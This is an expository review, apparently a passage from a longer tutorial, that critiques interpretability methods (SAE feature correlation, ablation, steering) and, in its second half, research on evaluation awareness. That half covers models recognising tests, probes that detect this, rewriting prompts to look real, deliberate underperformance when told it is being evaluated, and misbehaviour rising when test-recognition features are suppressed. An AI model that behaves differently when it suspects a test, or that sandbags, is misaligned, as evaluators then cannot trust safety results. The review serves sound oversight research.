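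The omitted-variable example is the closest to the running case. The two coordinates always have the same value, so the first predicts the output perfectly. Changing the first coordinate alone does nothing, because the output depends only on the second. Feature 8629 could be like the first coordinate, with some other feature that responds to the same template playing the part of the second. (The steering result makes this unlikely for feature 8629, but the correlation alone couldn't rule it out.)

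The last example shows a weakness in the attribution. Setting the activation to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0 on one prompt and changes nothing on the other, so the true average effect is −0.5. The probe gets this right, but the gradient doesn't, because an attribution is exact only for very small edits and ablation isn't always small.

For real features, gradients predicted the effects of ablation much better than the probe did. Guo and colleagues tested four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming capitals and subtracting two-digit numbers. They ablated one feature at a time and compared the change in the answer's log-probability with the gradient's and the probe's predictions. Where ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted its sign correctly in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, while the probe did so in 17–35%.

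Random guessing would get the sign right half the time, so the probe's figures need explaining. The probe reads only the last position of the prompt. If the feature is inactive there, the probe predicts no change, which Guo and colleagues count as a disagreement. Most SAE features are inactive at any given position, so many of the probe's failures are predictions of zero rather than of the opposite sign. In a later analysis, the researchers averaged the feature over all prompt positions, which removed nearly all of the zero predictions. The averaged probes still disagreed with the attribution about the sign in 34–54% of cases on GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, and in about 16% of only 23 cases on Llama.

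In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that their observational method ranked first raised this probability to 0.353, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter of the size. They chose this example after seeing their overall results and present it only as an illustration.

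### What carries over to prompting conditions

Guo and colleagues' percentages describe how features relate to the model's output, so they don't apply to the correlation between feature 8629 and the template. Guo and colleagues also hold prompt length constant in their groups, while the two templates differ in length by dozens of tokens.

The argument about missing information is stronger for a correlation between a feature and the prompt template, because that correlation doesn't use the model's output and would be the same if the model ignored the feature. The omitted-variable problem is also likely to be worse, since one template can shift thousands of features at once.

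Their remedy is easy to apply here. Here $F$ can be the log-probability of "Let" as the first token minus that of the number or symbol the model would otherwise write. The dot product of the feature's decoder direction and the gradient of $F$ at the last position of the direct prompt predicts whether a small push along that direction would make a worked solution more likely. One backward pass gives this prediction for every feature in the dictionary, so a researcher could compare feature 8629 with the other candidates before generating any answers.

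### Correlation as a way to find candidates

Correlation is still useful because interventions are too slow to run on every feature. Steering with each of 65,536 features on 1,000 questions would require generating more than 65 million answers, while correlations for all the features can be computed from one pass over the prompts.

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) builds a steering method on this idea. The method runs a model on a benchmark, correlates each SAE feature's activation on the generated tokens with whether the answer was successful, and keeps features with a positive correlation. During later generation, it adds each chosen feature at its average activation on the successful answers, so the steering strength is one the feature reaches naturally. One version uses only the most strongly correlated feature, and another uses the best feature from every layer. The table gives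 average scores for Gemma-2 2B.

| Benchmark | No steering | Best single feature | Best feature from each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 52.2% | 53.0% | 55.5% |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 46.6% | 46.6% | 73.8% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 54.4% | 53.6% | 40.3% |

Cho and colleagues selected the features behind the MMLU gain using 4,000 samples, and those behind the HarmBench gain using only 108. With 108 samples and 16,384 features in a layer, a common size, the strongest positive correlation would be about 0.37 even if no feature were related to the outcome. A sample this small was enough because the correlation only had to produce candidates. The steering test then showed that the chosen set was useful, though not which features in it mattered.

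The results also show the limits of a correlation. The most strongly correlated feature had almost no effect on any of the three benchmarks. GSM8K scores fell, and with a feature from every layer they had a standard deviation of 24 points over three random seeds. According to Cho and colleagues, the HarmBench gain mostly reflects a greater tendency to refuse, not better judgement about which requests are harmful. They also acknowledge that selecting features by correlation can pick up spurious associations.

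Cho and colleagues correlate features with success rather than with a prompting condition. Feature 8629 is the best evidence that comparing templates can find useful features.

Gradient-based attribution may be a better second filter than correlation alone. Guo and colleagues used each method to choose sets of up to ten features, then ablated the sets on new prompts. Ablating the sets chosen by attribution changed the answer's log-probability more than ablating those chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average change was 0.31 standard deviations for attribution and about 0.13 for correlation. The comparison somewhat favours attribution, because attribution selects features for the effect that the test measures.

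### Unnatural activation sizes

Steering shows what happens when a researcher sets a feature to a chosen value, which may be one that no prompt produces. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, pushing a feature by its maximum activation changed the most likely first answer token in 5–22% of cases, depending on the model, and pushing it by five times the maximum did so in 30–68%. At the larger size, the gradient predictions also failed for most features. A strong enough push along almost any direction will have some effect, so an effect at five times the maximum is weak evidence about the feature's ordinary role.

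The strength of 15 for feature 8629 is a multiple of the average size of its value before the cut-off. He and colleagues don't report that average, so it is unclear how the steered value compares with the feature's natural activations. Stating the steered value as a multiple of the feature's maximum under the chain-of-thought template would allow the comparison.

A better test would record the feature's activations on each question under the chain-of-thought template and insert them into the run with the direct template. Any change in the answer would then be an effect of the feature at a size that the template produces. For feature 8629, the effect on accuracy would have to be small because, by the earlier estimates, the feature fires during the first 20 steps in only between one in 18 and one in 9 chain-of-thought answers. On the other questions there would be little or nothing to insert.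 Even if every insertion corrected a wrong answer, accuracy would rise by at most 11 points, compared with 49 for steering and 55 for the chain-of-thought template.

### Redundancy and necessity

The same sparsity limits how necessary the feature can be. Ablating a feature that is already at zero changes nothing, so removing feature 8629 from the first 20 steps would leave at least eight in nine chain-of-thought answers unchanged. The model still writes out its working in nearly all of them. For most questions, then, the template must produce reasoning in some other way, unless the feature also fires at earlier prompt positions, which the activation scores don't cover.

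Redundancy would also explain why steering adds little under the chain-of-thought prompt, where accuracy rises only from 79.3% to 84.1%. The model may already have begun a worked solution without relying on this feature, which would leave little for steering to trigger. He et al. suggest instead that the feature is already strongly active under this prompt, but its average score of 0.10, with most scores at or near zero, doesn't support this.

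Redundancy makes negative ablation results hard to interpret. If two features can each start a worked solution, ablating either one alone has no effect, and a researcher who tests them separately will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Ablating both would reveal their role. But the number of possible groups grows quickly, and when a large group is ablated, such as the 25 features in Qwen3-4B, any effect could again be due to general damage to the model.

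Sufficiency is easier to demonstrate than necessity, but less informative. A sentence in the prompt is sufficient to start a worked solution, as is the average difference between the templates, and perhaps the word "Let" would be too. But none of these has to be part of the model's normal internal process.

He et al. have not published an ablation of feature 8629 itself. An informative ablation would have to cover every position in the prompt and the answer, and concentrate on questions where the feature fires. Collecting 100 such questions would take about 900 to 1,800 chain-of-thought prompts. A researcher could then check whether the model still opens with a worked solution on those questions when the feature is ablated, and compare the result with ablating other features equally active on the same questions.

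## Testing for features that register an evaluation

Developers test language models for harmful behaviour before release, assuming that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. This assumption fails if the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

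A model might also recognise a test without saying so, so researchers look for signs in its activations. The prompting condition here is whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. Heidari and colleagues studied six open models. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes an investigation of one of its own models before release.

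As with feature 8629, something else in the prompts could cause a difference in activations, and even a real representation of being tested might not affect behaviour.

### Prompt pairs and scores

All three teams built directions from pairs of contrasting prompts. Heidari and colleagues average the difference in activations over their pairs and score a new prompt by how far its activations lie along the result:

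$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[a(x_i^{\text{real}})-a(x_i^{\text{test}})\bigr], \qquad s(x) = \frac{a(x)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $a(x)$ is the list of activations for prompt $x$ at one layer, and a low score means that the prompt resembles the test side. In their pairs, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. Nguyen and colleagues instead used the same question in both prompts, such as whether the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation, and compared the activations at the answers "yes" and "no". Anthropic made each of its four directions from a single pair of short texts, for example one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one, and also used ten SAE features.

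| | Nguyen and colleagues | Heidari and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the direction | 203 questions about being tested | 16 prompt pairs | 4 single pairs, 10 SAE features |
| Score | Mean over all tokens | Last prompt token | Mean over tokens (for features) |
| Prompts compared | 400 from a dataset on situational awareness | 100 from an honesty benchmark, 100 from real users, redrawn ten times | The same tests in an early and a final version of the model |
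| Separation | ROC area 0.816 | ROC area above 0.7 at the best layer | No test v. real-use figure |
| Random directions | 0.517 | About 0.5 | Used for interventions only |

Nguyen and colleagues picked the best of 80 layers using the same 400 prompts that gave the area under the ROC curve of 0.816. If the prompts were evenly split, the best of 80 uninformative layers would reach only about 0.57 by chance, so picking the best layer can't explain the result.

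Anthropic compared two versions of a model on identical prompts, which ruled out prompt wording as an explanation for the change in feature activity. Several features related to fake or fictional content were in the top-ten lists of features that rose most on its tests for misaligned behaviour, but so were features for colons in data files, JavaScript code and word fragments. Anthropic singled out four features because their labels seemed relevant. This is a reasonable way to find candidates, but it is weak evidence that training strengthened a representation of being tested.

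### Other differences between tests and real use

Nguyen and colleagues checked two simple alternatives to evaluation awareness. Classifying the prompts by length alone gave an area of 0.584, and counting special characters gave 0.598. Neither could account for the probe's 0.816, though other differences in layout or topic still could. The researchers also read the highest- and lowest-scoring prompts. Those classified as tests often had more structure, and the probe could misclassify maths questions from real-use datasets as tests.

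A bigger problem is that another of their probes, trained on 612 true-or-false questions about facts, such as whether cells are the complex units of life, reached an area of 0.795 on the same 400 prompts. Its training questions weren't about evaluations. With 400 prompts, an area near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.02, so this probe did about as well as the one trained on questions about being tested. A possible reason is that both directions include the difference between answering "yes" and answering "no". However, the probe trained on questions about being tested transferred better to other datasets, including maths and science benchmarks and real user requests.

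Nguyen and colleagues then applied it to four sets of prompts that other researchers had written to test for deception. It classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts in the four sets as tests, and Nguyen and colleagues concluded that such tests may look artificial to models. The set with 100% consists of 1,494 transcripts about insider trading by an automated stock trader. They all describe the same kind of situation, so they amount to far fewer than 1,494 independent observations. The set with 94% has lettered answer options and a prescribed answer format, the kind of layout that Devbunova found her standard probe was detecting.

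Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 harmful requests from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe classified any request as a test. A model could fail to recognise these requests as tests because they may resemble what a malicious user would type. Even so, the result is consistent with the suspicion that the probe trained on all four combinations of layout and context had only learned to recognise its training collections.

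*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) uses the probe from Nguyen and colleagues to make test prompts look more like real ones. For each prompt, a language model writes seven versions without the surface cues of a test, and the researchers keep the one the probe rates most realistic. Part of the increase in the rating comes from choosing the highest of seven scores. If the scores vary randomly around the original prompt's score, the highest will on average be about 1.35 standard deviations above it. Any further increase would show that the probe responds to surface cues, since the rewriting is meant to change those and keep the meaning.

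Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that their test and real-use prompts differ in topic, style and length. They argue that the direction is unlikely to reflect those differences because the 16 pairs it came from match in all three. Using matched pairs is better than training a probe to separate benchmarks from user messages, but the direction could still respond to something else that the pairs and the test prompts share. Prompts in the honesty benchmark often give the model a role, such as a supermarket manager with instructions from a boss, and the researchers had removed conversations with system messages from the real-use set. A direction that partly reflects whether a prompt specifies who is speaking to whom would therefore also separate the two sets.

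Heidari and colleagues' results for Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model, are hard to reconcile with a general representation of being tested. When they averaged scores over all tokens, the middle layers gave an area under the ROC curve of about 0.3. A value below 0.5 means the probe tended to score the benchmark prompts as more like real use than the actual user messages. They describe this as a real separation whose sign depends on the benchmark. But a direction that represents "this is a test" should have the same sign on every benchmark, so the reversal suggests that the probe was picking up some other property of the prompts.

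### Random directions are a weak control

Heidari and colleagues also scored the prompts along random directions and got areas under the ROC curve near 0.5. They take this as confirmation that the separation is specific to their direction, but the average would be close to 0.5 for any two sets of prompts, however different. This is because a random direction is as likely to be drawn as its opposite, and if one gives an area of $A$, the other gives $1-A$.

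The useful figure is how far a single random direction typically falls from 0.5, on either side. The published bands around the average are narrow, but they may understate this distance, because the description of the random seeds suggests that each of the ten repeats averaged several directions. Averaging would make the bands narrower than the spread of single directions.

A stricter control would use directions built in the same way for unrelated contrasts, such as formal versus casual wording. Nguyen and colleagues in effect ran such a control with their probe trained on factual questions, which nearly matched their main probe.

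SAE features need their own comparison. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built SAEs whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. These scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on classifying text from a few features (0.69 against 0.72). A plausible label and good separation therefore aren't enough to show that training found a meaningful feature.

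### Does the signal predict what the model says?

If the direction represents being tested, the model might mention a test more often on prompts that score as more test-like. Heidari and colleagues checked this on 1,000 prompts from the honesty benchmark, with three answers to each. GPT-5.4 rated every answer from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model changes its answer because of the test). For every model, at least 93.9% of answers scored 0.

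The rank correlation between probe score and rating did not exceed 0.19 in absolute value at any layer. In four of the six models, the peak correlation was below the highest correlation from random directions. Heidari and colleagues conclude that models' internal representations are only loosely connected to their outputs.

With so few nonzero ratings, however, the correlation could hardly have been large. If a share $p$ of answers has a nonzero rating and the probe ranks all of those above the rest, the rank correlation is still only

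$$\rho_{\max} \approx \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

Nemotron had 5 nonzero ratings in 3,000 answers, which gives a ceiling of 0.07. Averaging the three answers to each prompt raises the ceiling to about 0.12. For Qwen3-32B, 5.3% of answers had a nonzero rating, so the ceiling for single answers is 0.39. The observed peak of 0.188 is about half of that. All the prompts came from a test, so the analysis couldn't show whether the models mention testing more often in tests than in real use.

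Heidari and colleagues repeated the analysis with ratings from 0 to 100. On the Olmo models trained to follow instructions, 57–67% of answers then scored above zero, which removed the low ceiling, but the correlation was still no better than for random directions. However, the new ratings measured something else. Of 80 sampled answers that scored high on the new scale and 0 on the old one, only 4 explicitly mentioned an evaluation. Most of the others discussed the role or instructions the model had received.

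Anthropic asked a similar question about its four features, using an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It collected ten answers to each of 100 honeypot prompts, artificial scenarios that give the model an opportunity to misbehave. The features distinguished modestly between answers that mentioned a test and those that didn't. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour weakly but better than chance. Both relationships were weaker when Anthropic measured the features on the prompt alone, which gives only 100 different readings for the 1,000 answers. Anthropic stresses that the features leave most of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

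### Interventions

Nguyen and colleagues used 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge to see whether steering could undo deliberate underperformance. Llama answered 58.6% correctly under normal instructions and 15.6% when told to do badly because it was being evaluated. They measured the share of this gap that each intervention recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered accuracy}-15.6}{58.6-15.6}$$

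Steering with the probe recovered less than 5%, and steering with the best SAE feature recovered about 25%. An unrelated feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8%. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that this was not an evaluation recovered 83%.

Random guessing would explain the emoticon result. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, which the formula converts to a recovery of 22%. Steering with the emoticon feature brought accuracy to almost exactly 25%. Even the best feature reached only about 26%, one standard error above guessing. Any disturbance that stops the model from picking wrong answers on purpose, without helping it pick right ones, would look like partial recovery. The researchers suspected something similar, writing that the features may only have added "more targeted noise".

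Heidari and colleagues found that pushing activations towards the test side of their direction made models mention evaluation more often. The average rating rose by about 1.5 points on the 0–3 scale in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Some of the stronger pushes made Qwen3-32B return empty answers. The researchers describe random-direction controls for the classification and correlation analyses but not for steering. A direction built from prompts about AI evaluators may also make the model more likely to write about evaluators, whether or not it recognises that it is being tested.

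Anthropic's interventions are better evidence because Anthropic measured what the model did. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved on the 100 honeypot prompts and mentioned a test more than 80% of the time. Suppressing any of the 14 directions and features reduced these mentions. Misbehaviour rose to 8–9% in the most extreme cases and stayed between 0% and 5% in most of the others. Suppressing ten random SAE features of matching size reduced the mentions less and produced no misbehaviour.

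The increase comes from a small number of prompts. The unmodified model misbehaved on none of them, so every change was towards misbehaviour. A paired sign test gives a p-value of 0.06 for five changed prompts, 0.008 for eight and 0.004 for nine. A Bonferroni correction for 14 interventions lowers the threshold to 0.0036, which even nine changed prompts narrowly miss. The correction is probably too strict here, because it does not account for the random features or for the similar results from several of the 14 interventions. However, Anthropic chose the strength of the interventions partly to maximise their visible effects, and matched the size of the random features to the SAE features but not to the directions from prompt pairs.

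The effect also depended on the scenario. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, suppression led to misbehaviour in one or a few cases, and on a test about financial crimes it led to none. In the honeypot test, the model under suppression never misbehaved more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4 did without any intervention, which was on about 11% of the prompts. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains only part of the newer model's better behaviour.

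Some of these directions probably influence behaviour, but it is less clear that they do so by representing a test. One of the features with the strongest effects responds to "fake or suspicious content". Suppressing it might make the model represent a scenario as real, or it might make the model less sensitive to suspicious requests in both tests and real use. The failures in Anthropic's longer simulated conversations fit the second explanation, because the model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own.

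Anthropic raised a similar possibility in 2026 about a later model, in a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic reported that suppressing such representations modestly increased cooperation with misuse, and cautioned that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the same safeguard would also work outside tests. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

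Researchers could compare the two explanations without intervening, by measuring the features on real misuse attempts, equally harmful test prompts, and harmless prompts from both real use and tests. A feature for suspicious content should be active on harmful prompts from either source, while a feature for being tested should be active on test prompts even when they are harmless.
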